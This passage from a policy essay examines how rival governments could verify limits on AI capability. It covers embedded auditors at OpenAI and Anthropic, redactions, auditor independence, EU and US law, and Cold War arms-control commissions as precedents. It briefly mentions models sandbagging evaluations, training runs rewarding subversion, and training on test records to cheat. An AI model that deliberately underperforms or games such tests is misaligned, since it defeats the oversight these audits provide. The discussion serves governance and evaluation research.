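| **Comment on redactions** | METR may say whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

The other three agreements are narrower or less specific. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is smaller than METR had proposed. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its work is mainly for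 OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish some findings.

Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Slack access may matter because METR's audit of Anthropic drew its figures for staff productivity partly from informal Slack polls. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. thezvi's main complaint is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

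OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list and can request a formal statement about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, argued that the assessors would get deep access to the tools and models most important for testing key safety claims. That may be enough for a narrow question, such as whether one training run rewarded subversion, for which an assessor probably needs the records of that run more than the company's Slack. But the arrangement is poor for finding problems nobody thought to put in the scope, and OpenAI says it wants the assessors to uncover failures it had not anticipated.

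None of the four projects would establish whether a model is below a capability threshold, because they all concern alignment, safeguards or the training process. Even if Apollo found that OpenAI's training had never rewarded subversion, that would not show how skilled Astra is at cyberattacks. METR's wider remit at Anthropic could include capability, but its audit of research acceleration there began months earlier under separate terms.

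### Staff who deal with auditors

The OpenAI agreements followed a dispute over three safety researchers whom the company dismissed in October. All three had worked closely on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to a second-hand account from thezvi, OpenAI said it dismissed them for inappropriately sharing information during an outside collaboration on safety.

The researchers see the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to "quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni recalled that outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week. He said he asked colleagues why such talks were needed when Altman had already committed to far more.

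Both accounts could be true, since the researchers may have broken a rule and OpenAI may also have narrowed its plans. The public evidence does not show whether the dismissals were fair. Either way, the remaining staff have a new reason to be careful about what they tell an assessor. An agreement that relied on interviews would need written rules on what staff may share, so that employees would know beforehand whether an honest answer could get them fired.

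### What the public can see

Developers have started to let auditors describe what they had to leave out. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, agreed in an earlier pilot at OpenAI to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose redactions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The newer agreements with Apollo and METR give auditors more freedom to disclose redactions.

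An auditor's right to describe redactions does not limit how many the developer makes. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, the published version had five redactions. METR (2026) commented on each and found that disclosure would have had some downside for Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk. By contrast, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

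Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. This is a better argument for secrecy than most, because publication could increase the danger under investigation. But the secrecy means readers have to take METR's word for the result, and METR's own staff disagreed about parts of it. A rival government that did not already trust METR would learn little from the public version.

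Private access can also show whether a developer's public claim matches its own analysis. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. There, it put its central estimate just below 2 and wrote that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public claim was defensible. But the claim left out how close the estimate was to 2, which is what another party to an agreement would most need to know.

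### Independence and who pays

The AI Evaluator Forum, which promotes standards for outside assessment, published an open letter six days after Amodei's call. More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for at least five things:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control. Developers don't own or govern them, don't do other significant business with them, and don't make payment depend on the findings.
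2. Developers embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where their conclusions differ.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access. They can speak directly to the company's board, and redaction is time-limited and protects only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
4. Developers can't retaliate, for example through lawsuits, and evaluators have funding that will continue after an unflattering report.
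5. Evaluators have access equivalent to that of senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, with exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties.

METR's terms at Anthropic come fairly close to meeting the fifth condition, apart from the exception for model architecture. That exception could matter, given how much METR learned from the four companies' designs in the spring. Apollo's restricted contact with staff falls well short of the condition. Transluce's chief executive signed the letter in a personal capacity, and two months later Transluce accepted a six-week project with far less access than the letter describes. Evaluators benefit from conditions like these but can't easily insist on them when the alternative is no access.

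Money creates a similar problem. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work. Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners, having announced in December 2025 that they would set up a joint group. On a plain reading, these ties break the forum's first condition, because Accenture would put its other revenue at risk by publishing a damaging report. Goodfire's position at OpenAI is also awkward. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

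METR avoids part of the problem by refusing payment for its assessments. Donors fund it, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. But developers give METR free use of their models, which it needs for its research, and access to their internal systems. A developer could therefore punish METR by not inviting it back, even though this wouldn't reduce its income. METR's account of its spring pilot shows that this kind of dependence can influence a report even without payment.

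Independent funding would help most if someone other than the developer also chose the auditor. For example, a levy on all large developers could pay for audits assigned by a separate body. Auditors would then lose nothing by reaching an unwelcome conclusion, provided the developer couldn't refuse them entry. Developers have a legitimate interest in who enters, because they fear that evaluators could take secrets to rivals. METR has also reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but an auditor that holds the secrets of four leading developers is an obvious target for theft.

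### Whether developers act on the findings

Even a fully independent audit changes little if the developer can ignore it. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for public evidence of what happens after an outside evaluation. They collected 449 reports from March 2023 to August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and identified 1,120 separate findings about leading models.

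The team classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the team's preset criteria for significant risk. For each one, the team looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and credited the finding. In 154 cases, or 86 per cent, the team found no such response.

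Only 25 of the 179 serious findings, about 14 per cent, had a documented response. Developers did not necessarily ignore the rest, because a company may fix a problem quietly, or fix it without naming the people who found it. If developers acted on half of the 179, they documented and credited about 28 per cent of their responses, and if they acted on all of them, about one in seven. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities. Another party to an agreement couldn't either, because it would see the same public record, so for verification an undocumented fix is not much better than no fix.

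Governments acted on outside findings only slightly more visibly. The team found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some uptake in policy, and only one case involved binding action. Casper had also signed the forum's letter, so he was not neutral about stronger oversight, but his team defined its terms explicitly enough for others to repeat the count. An agreement could remove much of the ambiguity by setting a deadline for the developer to respond and letting the auditor return to check the response.

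### What the law requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, comes close to requiring outside assessment. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to having qualified, independent evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks, in addition to their own testing. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early enough and could not find a suitable evaluator. The second exception could be important while few organisations have the necessary skills. A developer might also fail to find a qualified evaluator because it offered poor terms.

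American state legislators have also taken up outside assessment, in Illinois with SB 315 and in California with SB 813 and AB 1405. The 2025 draft of SB 813 would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. That protection would have given developers a reason to seek an audit, but also to look for a lenient certifier. The 2025 draft of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out audits required by state law, and would have set rules for their conduct. Such rules could reduce the risk of lenient certification.

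The main federal commitment is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which leading developers promised to use independent outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its four agreements. These arrangements do not give an outside auditor a general right to enter a developer, choose which records to read and report whether a model exceeds an agreed limit on ability.

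### What an audit adds to a test

When a developer's test finds no sign of a banned ability, an auditor can check how thorough the search was. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has the ability before the test finds nothing. If the test would miss a real ability half the time, the chance falls only to 11 per cent. If the audit shows that the developer used its best harness, spent enough on each attempt and searched the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate failure, the inspector might put the risk of a miss at 10 per cent, and the chance that the model has the ability falls to 2.4 per cent. An audit can also make a test less reassuring. If the records show hurried elicitation that would miss the ability nine times in ten, the chance falls only to 18 per cent.

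Auditors can also correct mistakes in the developer's case, as METR did with Anthropic's staff survey, and find models that the developer never submitted for testing. The acceleration audit surprised well-informed people, which is the strongest sign that it added something. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

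Auditors need time to get results like these. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site, compared with 11 weeks for METR's Anthropic audit. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they warned had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". If an auditor's agents run on the developer's own models, the audit also depends partly on the system it is meant to check.

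More time and access would not have removed the main uncertainty at Anthropic. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the purpose of deep access as closing the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and "what the company itself understands". If the company doesn't know whether AI has doubled its pace of research, an auditor who fully closes that gap won't know either. The same applies to an ability that nobody at the developer has looked for, since records of the five harnesses staff tried can't show that a sixth would have worked.

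An auditor can learn more than the developer knows only by running new experiments, as METR did with its eight open-ended challenges. This requires computing power, a version of the model without safeguards and the freedom to pursue questions outside the agreed scope. If it is still unclear whether the model exceeds the limit, the auditor can at least establish that the developer is genuinely uncertain too and has not withheld a more damaging result. The parties' agreement would have to specify whether the developer may continue in that case.

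## Standing bodies that interpret limits and settle disputes

Drafters can't foresee every system a limit will have to cover, even if they decide in advance what should happen when the evidence about a model is inconclusive. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated research twice within five months, and it didn't need anyone else's agreement to do so. Rival governments with a similar limit would need someone with the authority to interpret it between negotiations.

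A numerical limit needs less interpretation than a qualitative one. After the naval powers defined "standard displacement", they could still argue about what a ship weighed, but a better measurement would in principle have settled the argument. Under a qualitative limit, two parties can accept every measurement and still disagree about whether the result amounts to "dramatically" faster research. New kinds of system also raise questions that the drafters never considered. For example, a limit on "a model" may or may not cover a company running a thousand copies of a permitted model that together can do what the agreement forbids. Without an interpreter, each party would apply the reading that suited it until they negotiated a new text.

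### Two commissioners in Geneva

The United States proposed a permanent body for such questions in late 1969, when it began talks with the Soviet Union on strategic weapons. The two governments set up the Standing Consultative Commission in December 1972, under the ABM Treaty. Its American members described its work at a closed hearing, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee later published as *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979).

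Either side could raise questions about compliance and about "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". A government could therefore ask about a strange silo without accusing the other side of a violation. The commission also agreed procedures for dismantling weapons, discussed interference with each side's satellites, and could consider amendments. Each government appointed a commissioner, a deputy and advisers, and the two commissioners took turns presiding. The commission had no neutral chair and no inspectors. It held 15 sessions in its first six and a half years, all in Geneva.

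The commission met in private, and neither side was supposed to publish the proceedings unless both agreed. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner in 1979, thought this privacy contributed substantially to the commission's success, though he acknowledged it conflicted with the American preference for openness. His predecessor, Sidney Graybeal, explained that privacy let the two sides clear up ambiguities before outsiders concluded that the agreements were failing. It also let them discuss what they had seen without revealing how they had seen it.

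The early record was fairly good. In 1973 American intelligence noticed silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile sites. The Soviet side explained that they were launch-control centres, and the United States closed the question in 1977, after its own intelligence had reached the same conclusion. When the Soviet side complained that shelters over American silos might conceal something, the United States made them almost 50 per cent smaller. In 1976, before the United States had raised the issue, the Soviet side admitted that it had missed a deadline for dismantling 41 old launchers.

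### A definition written after the dispute

The commission's most useful precedent for AI concerns a Soviet air-defence radar that seemed to track missiles in 1973 and 1974. The Soviet Union might have been preparing a banned missile defence, or it might have been using the radar to measure its own missile tests, a use it considered legal. It denied any test "in an ABM mode", but the activity soon stopped.

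The Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement Regarding Certain Provisions of Articles II, IV, and VI*, reached in November 1978, counts a missile-defence radar as tested if, for example, it tracks a strategic missile and guides an interceptor towards it, whether or not the interceptor hits. The parties also promised not to use air-defence radars to measure strategic missiles in flight. Each side gave up a possibly harmless activity because the other couldn't distinguish it from a harmful one, and neither had to admit a violation. Parties to an AI agreement could similarly promise not to train models on records of an agreed test, even for legitimate research, because outsiders couldn't distinguish that from preparing a model to cheat.

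The statement deliberately left some questions open. If either side built an interceptor that didn't need radar guidance, the commission would have to discuss how the definition applied to it. The Standing Consultative Commission (1985) later tightened the rules again so that neither side would launch strategic missiles towards a test range while air-defence equipment was operating there.

However, the commissioners couldn't supply a definition that their governments had refused to accept. A 1972 agreement banned converting launchers for "light" missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones but didn't define "heavy". On the last day of the talks, the United States announced its own definition, which the Soviet Union rejected. When the Soviet Union deployed a much larger "light" missile, the SS-19, the commission discussed the issue in 1975 but left it to the SALT II negotiators, who finally agreed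 on a dividing line based on weight and payload.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983 the United States detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards, and this one was more than 450 miles from the nearest border and pointed across Soviet territory. But the treaty exempted radars for tracking objects in space, and the Soviet Union claimed that this was one.

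Gertz (1985), in *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*, uses a leaked American report to describe the argument inside the commission. The American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, asked the Soviet Union to stop building until the two sides had settled the question. His counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, called the charge "groundless". Ellis replied that the radar looked like known early-warning radars, filled a gap in their coverage, and couldn't follow the launches and landings it was supposed to monitor. His case was strong, but nobody on the commission had the authority to rule on it.

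Whether the radar violated the treaty was also legally disputed, because the exemption depended on purpose and the radar was unfinished. An article in the Los Angeles Times (1986) argued that the Soviet Union had not technically violated the treaty as long as the radar wasn't working as an early-warning station. In a report to Congress, Reagan (1984) called the radar "almost certainly" a violation, and a year later his administration dropped the qualification. Vitaly Katayev, a Soviet official, agreed in private, writing in a December 1986 note published by George Washington University that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inland.

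The two governments settled the dispute outside the commission. According to the U.S. government's *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), the United States had pressed its complaint for more than five years and would not conclude another strategic arms treaty while the radar existed. The foreign ministers took over the search for a compromise and, according to the State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, discussed dismantling the radar and perhaps building a space facility on the site.

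In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his parliament that the radar "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty". The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) reports that he implied the military had misled the country's civilian leaders about it. If that is true, some of the officials who defended the radar may not have known they were wrong. A government that speaks for an AI company, or an executive who speaks for a research team, could easily defend a violation without knowing it.

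The commission could not impose sanctions (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017), and by the mid-1980s the Americans had also lost faith in it. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reported considerable support in the Reagan administration for scrapping it. American instructions for a review of the ABM Treaty, in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, told the delegation to avoid technical issues and "precise legal meanings". A consultative body can do little once one side stops consulting, though the instructions were understandable if the violation was obvious. The commission worked when there was an honest explanation or when the activity was easy to give up. The Soviet Union lost little by switching off an air-defence radar during missile tests, but it had spent years building the 22-storey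 station at Krasnoyarsk.

### Chemical inspectors and the biological gap

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has the staff that the commission lacked. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which it implements, sets a broad qualitative limit by banning every toxic chemical except those meant for permitted purposes, in types and quantities that fit those purposes. It also lists particular chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection. A board of scientific advisers follows developments in chemistry, and members can change the lists. In 2019, a year after the Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, they added the Novichok family, which the general ban already covered. An AI agreement could copy this structure, with a lasting description of the forbidden ability and a list of tests that a standing body could extend without a new treaty.

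The convention also lets any member demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory. The accused government can't refuse, and the organisation's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. No member asked for one in the convention's first 25 years. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) shows that the organisation still prepares for one.

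*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection after the 2018 attack in Douma, instead of bombing suspected sites. A government may hesitate to request one because inspectors who arrive too late and find nothing could appear to clear the accused. In Syria, the OPCW used special missions instead, including a team that identifies those responsible for attacks. OPCW (2026) reports that Syria first accepted that team's mandate under the authorities that replaced the Assad government. Even an organisation with legal rights of access may therefore have to wait for a cooperative government.

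Some of its cases depend as much on the context in which a chemical was used as on the chemical itself. Police may use riot-control agents such as tear gas, but armies may not use them as a method of warfare. According to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, delivered in November 2026, the organisation's staff found that a Ukrainian report accusing Russia of such use met their methodological standards. Britain then asked the organisation to identify those responsible.

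Members can also weaken the inspectors by not paying their contributions, even if they don't dispute any findings. Shorouk News' *طهران تتهم واشنطن بعرقلة عمل منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية* reports that the United States had not paid most of its 2026 contribution of about €17 million to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The organisation's director-general has warned that she may have to suspend some monitoring in 2027.

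The Biological Weapons Convention has only a small administrative support unit. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) attributes its lack of a verification system partly to disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls. In a 1984 report, Reagan accused the Soviet Union of involvement in the use of toxin weapons in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Some American scientists later argued that the "yellow rain" collected as evidence in Southeast Asia was bee droppings. The convention had no inspectors to take samples and no panel to judge between the two explanations, and the United States never withdrew the charge.

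### What the existing AI institutions can do

These cases suggest that a standing body on AI should interpret disputed terms, keep the tests up to date, receive evidence in confidence, judge ambiguous cases and report breaches. The UK's AISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Commission's AI Office already do some of this work.

| Job | UK AISI | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
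|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret terms | Has no binding limit to interpret | Helps develop voluntary standards | Helps the Commission write guidelines, subject to the EU courts |
| Update tests | Builds its own | Builds its own | Can evaluate models or appoint experts to do so |
| Receive evidence in confidence | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | Can demand documents and access to the model |
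| Judge ambiguous cases | Publishes results without legal effect | Publishes results without legal effect | Investigates whether a provider has broken the AI Act |
| Report breaches | Can't make a legal finding | Can't make a legal finding | The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

AISI and CAISI cannot force a company to hand over an unreleased model, so they depend on the developer's consent. Anyone can test a model whose weights the developer has published, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's. Voluntary access has produced valuable evidence, including AISI's tests of Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. But a developer that expects a bad result can offer less time, an earlier checkpoint or nothing, and an institute that wants to see the next model has a reason not to complain too strongly.

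The EU has had stronger powers since August 2026. If a provider's documents don't show whether it complies, or if a model may pose a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model directly. It can request access to the model through the provider's interface, or to the source code, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the office to a risk.

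On paper the AI Office can therefore do nearly all of the five jobs, but for a different kind of rule. The AI Act requires providers of models with "high-impact capabilities" to assess and reduce the risks, rather than capping general ability. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but the provider can argue otherwise. The Commission can change that number as technology develops. START I used the same kind of presumption. But the act excludes military uses and mainly covers models on the European market, so a developer that keeps its best model for its own research may fall outside it.

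### Proposals for an international body

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested an international authority, like the IAEA, to inspect AI projects above some level of ability or computing power. Daley proposes a more detailed version for an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare large training runs. A jointly run technical secretariat would receive narrow reports of chip use, compare them with inventories and ask for access when the two didn't match. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. A separate panel of cleared or jointly trusted experts would test the monitoring methods, keep the sensitive details secret and publish its conclusions, including how uncertain they are.

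Daley describes this as a warning system because the secretariat would monitor computation rather than ability. A body overseeing a qualitative limit would need staff to evaluate models as well as staff to track computation, and it would need the right to test models.

Even a numerical limit, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, could need frequent revision. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the parties would have to cut the limit on training runs by two-thirds every year to keep the same level of ability out of reach. If they changed it only at five-year reviews, like those of the ABM Treaty, the effective scale of a permitted run would grow 243-fold (3⁵) between reviews. If they changed it at two sessions a year, it would grow about 1.7-fold between sessions.

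With regular cuts, the limit would fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² operations in a little over four years. The 16 H100 chips that the draft allows outside monitored facilities could perform that many operations in less than a month, so the parties would have to revise the rules on chips as well as the threshold. A government whose companies were close to the limit could hold up both changes. If the limit instead fell automatically each year unless the parties agreed to stop it, the side that wanted a higher limit would have to persuade the others.

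### Capture, delay and politics

Most people who understand the most capable models work for developers or used to, and a standing body would have to recruit from the same small group. Its evaluators might come to share the companies' view of which risks are realistic, or hope to work for them later. Independent funding and rules on employment would help, as would hiring evaluators from several countries, although each might favour its own country's companies.

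Delay may be harder to fix. The United States and the Soviet Union took four years to resolve the question of the launch-control silos, about five to define a test in an ABM mode, and six to settle the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar. These delays were tolerable because missiles and radars take years to build. If a body took a year to rule on an AI model, the developer would often have replaced the model by then.

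Confidentiality helped the commissioners speak frankly, but it meant the public heard about the argument over Krasnoyarsk from a leak. For AI, the body could publish its finding, its level of confidence and any dissent while the parties kept test tasks and model details secret. But even a short statement, such as "the model completed the attack with a widely available harness", can reveal something and might encourage others to try.

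The most serious objection is that experts may never be able to say how much verification is enough. Daley takes this point from Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Each figure reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, rather than a conclusion from seismology. The talks failed to produce a full ban, and the treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

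Opponents of a nuclear test ban also used real technical doubts to argue against it. A country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity. Critics emphasised the assumptions that made this look easy and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as reason enough to reject a ban, while supporters emphasised how difficult muffling would be. Similarly, someone can always propose an untried harness that might reveal a banned ability in an AI system, so a government that dislikes an agreement can always call it unverifiable.

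Parties can limit this by agreeing on a tolerance before a dispute arises. Under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, the two sides agreed that one or two slight, unintended excesses a year would not count as violations. Even so, Reagan called several Soviet tests a "likely" violation in his report, while admitting that the evidence was ambiguous. Technical experts can narrow the range of reasonable disagreement, but governments still decide what to do within it. A standing body is useful here mainly because it can make governments choose a standard before they know whose model will violate it.

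### One model, two results

Under a hypothetical agreement, no model may complete a simulated attack on an agreed network in more than 20 per cent of runs, "using tools available to a skilled user". An American institute tests an American company's model with a standard harness, and the model succeeds in 1 of 20 runs. A Chinese institute tests the same model with its own harness, and the model succeeds in 9 of 20. The American government announces that the model complies, and the Chinese government says it breaches the agreement.

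Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since one this large would arise less than 1 per cent of the time if the model's true success rate were the same in both tests. The American result, one success in 20, is consistent with a true rate of up to 25 per cent, so it doesn't show that the model complies with the limit even with the standard harness. The Chinese result is consistent with true rates from 23 to 68 per cent, all above the limit.

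A standing body would first establish whether both institutes had tested the same checkpoint, with the same safeguards removed and the same budget for each run. Its staff would read the records of the nine successes to see whether the model had found a flaw in the simulation or received a hint about the solution. Then each institute would run the other's harness 20 times. If the Americans also got about nine successes with the Chinese harness, the harness would explain the difference, and the higher score would be the better evidence of what the model can do. If they got only one, the body would look for another difference between the laboratories. At the median price of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, the 40 extra runs would cost about $6,700 and could be finished within days.

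More runs can't settle the remaining question of whether the Chinese harness counts as a tool "available to a skilled user". Suppose five engineers spent three months building it. A criminal gang might not manage that, but a foreign intelligence service could. The body would have to decide which kind of user the drafters had in mind. It could then issue a general ruling, much like the 1978 statement, that any harness counts if a team of a given size could build it in a given time without knowing the test answers.

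If both governments had to consent to that ruling, as they did in the Standing Consultative Commission, the American side could insist on the standard harness for years while the company kept using the model. To avoid this, the agreement could impose stricter safeguards as soon as one institute reported a credible breach, and require an expert panel to decide the case within, say, 60 days if the governments had not. A rival might abuse this rule to slow a competitor, so the accuser should have to hand over its harness and full records. That would discourage frivolous complaints, but it might also discourage a valid one if the accuser's own hackers relied on the same harness.

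## How rival parties can check each other

A party under inspection has even more to lose by sharing evidence than an accuser has when it must hand over its harness, because most proof of compliance also contains information a rival could use against the inspected party. Rivals have found ways around this problem for missiles and nuclear tests. Researchers have designed similar methods for AI, but most still need years of development.

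### Enough access for one side, tolerable to the other

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals seldom limit their weapons because inspectors with enough access to verify a limit would also see too much else. They think the fear that the other side will cheat explains too little, because a state that is keeping to a limit can prove it by letting inspectors in. With enough access, inspectors would catch any cheating at once, so neither side would have to trust the other.

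Their model has two states. One could arm in secret, and the other rewards it for holding back and watches for cheating. In each period, a secret effort costs k and succeeds with probability λ, in which case everyone finds out. If it fails, the watching state still detects it with probability τ. S is the value the deal creates, which is the most the cheat can lose if caught. G is what the cheat would gain from being armed, compared with being punished. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the state complies if

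(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the expected cost of discovery and the right side is the expected gain from cheating. Suppose S is 5, G is 30 and k is 0.5, in arbitrary units. If a secret effort has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, monitors must detect at least 44 per cent of failed efforts. If that chance rises to 15 per cent, they must detect at least 76 per cent. Monitoring must also be closer when cheating would shift the balance of power further, so a ban on nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred weapons.

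The inequality sets a minimum level of access. There is also a maximum, beyond which the inspecting state learns so much about the other's weaknesses that it would do better to abandon the deal and exploit them. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. If inspections revealed only whether the other state was complying, there would be no maximum, and the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

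Iraq shows what can happen when inspectors need more access than a government can safely allow. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. They needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but visits would also have shown them how his guards protected him. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Senior American officials took Iraq's resistance as evidence that it was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. An AI agreement that treated any refusal of access as a breach could repeat this mistake.

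States also hide weakness. In the early 1930s Britain resisted inspections of its land and air forces partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and it did not want France or Germany to know.

During negotiations over the INF Treaty, the Americans first proposed inspecting almost any missile-related site at any time, then concluded that they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. They later proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles. They knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but considered that risk acceptable.

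Coe and Vaynman have good evidence of what governments feared, including British cabinet papers and recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings. They note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. That makes the cases important, but it doesn't show that fear of inspection caused that share of the arming.

Their model also assumes that full access would reveal whether a state was cheating, and that monitors never raise a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms wouldn't change their results, but that a higher rate makes deals harder to sustain. Both assumptions are doubtful for a limit on AI capability. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic without settling whether the company had crossed its own threshold, and the testers in the sandbagging contest at first flagged all three honest models as sandbagging.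 A state could therefore give its rival full access to its laboratories and still fail to convince it that the limit was being kept.

### When better analysis makes agreement harder

Daley argues that better software can make agreement harder, even though it should let inspectors learn more from less access. Suppose a laboratory regularly sends a rival short confirmations that its chips have done only permitted work. The timing of these confirmations may reveal how often the laboratory runs experiments, and gaps may show how reliable its chips are. The rival can combine the confirmations with satellite images and records of power use and hiring, and can store everything for more capable AI systems to analyse later.

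In Daley's account, this starts a feedback loop. The inspected state fears what the rival could infer, so it provides less data. The rival is then less sure of compliance and asks for more access. Domestic opponents of the agreement use the remaining doubt to demand stricter checks, which makes the inspected state more worried about spying. Better analysis helps the rival detect cheating, but it also gives the inspected state more to fear from each piece of data.

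Daley argues this but does not test it, and the INF sensor suggests that good design can limit the effect. A device that gives one yes-or-no answer releases at most one bit of information, no matter how capable the software that analyses the answer, although repeated checks and their timing can reveal more. Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means separating evidence of compliance from other secrets and letting the inspected party verify what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. Researchers have reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks. Daley says it is still conjecture whether this would work against a state.

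Checking a capability limit is harder to do without exposing secrets, because a model's ability is often the secret itself, whereas a missile's type was separate from most of the secrets inside the factory. If a test shows that a country's best model can't break into a well-defended network, the rival learns both that the country is complying and that it is weak at cyberattacks. The parties could reveal less by releasing only a pass or a fail, but they would then lose the detailed scores that could warn them when a model is getting close to the limit.

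### Measuring each other's tests

American accusations that Soviet nuclear tests exceeded 150 kilotons relied heavily on distant seismic measurements. To estimate an explosion's yield from such measurements, scientists need to know how the local rock carries the shock, and the Americans had little direct data from the Soviet test site.

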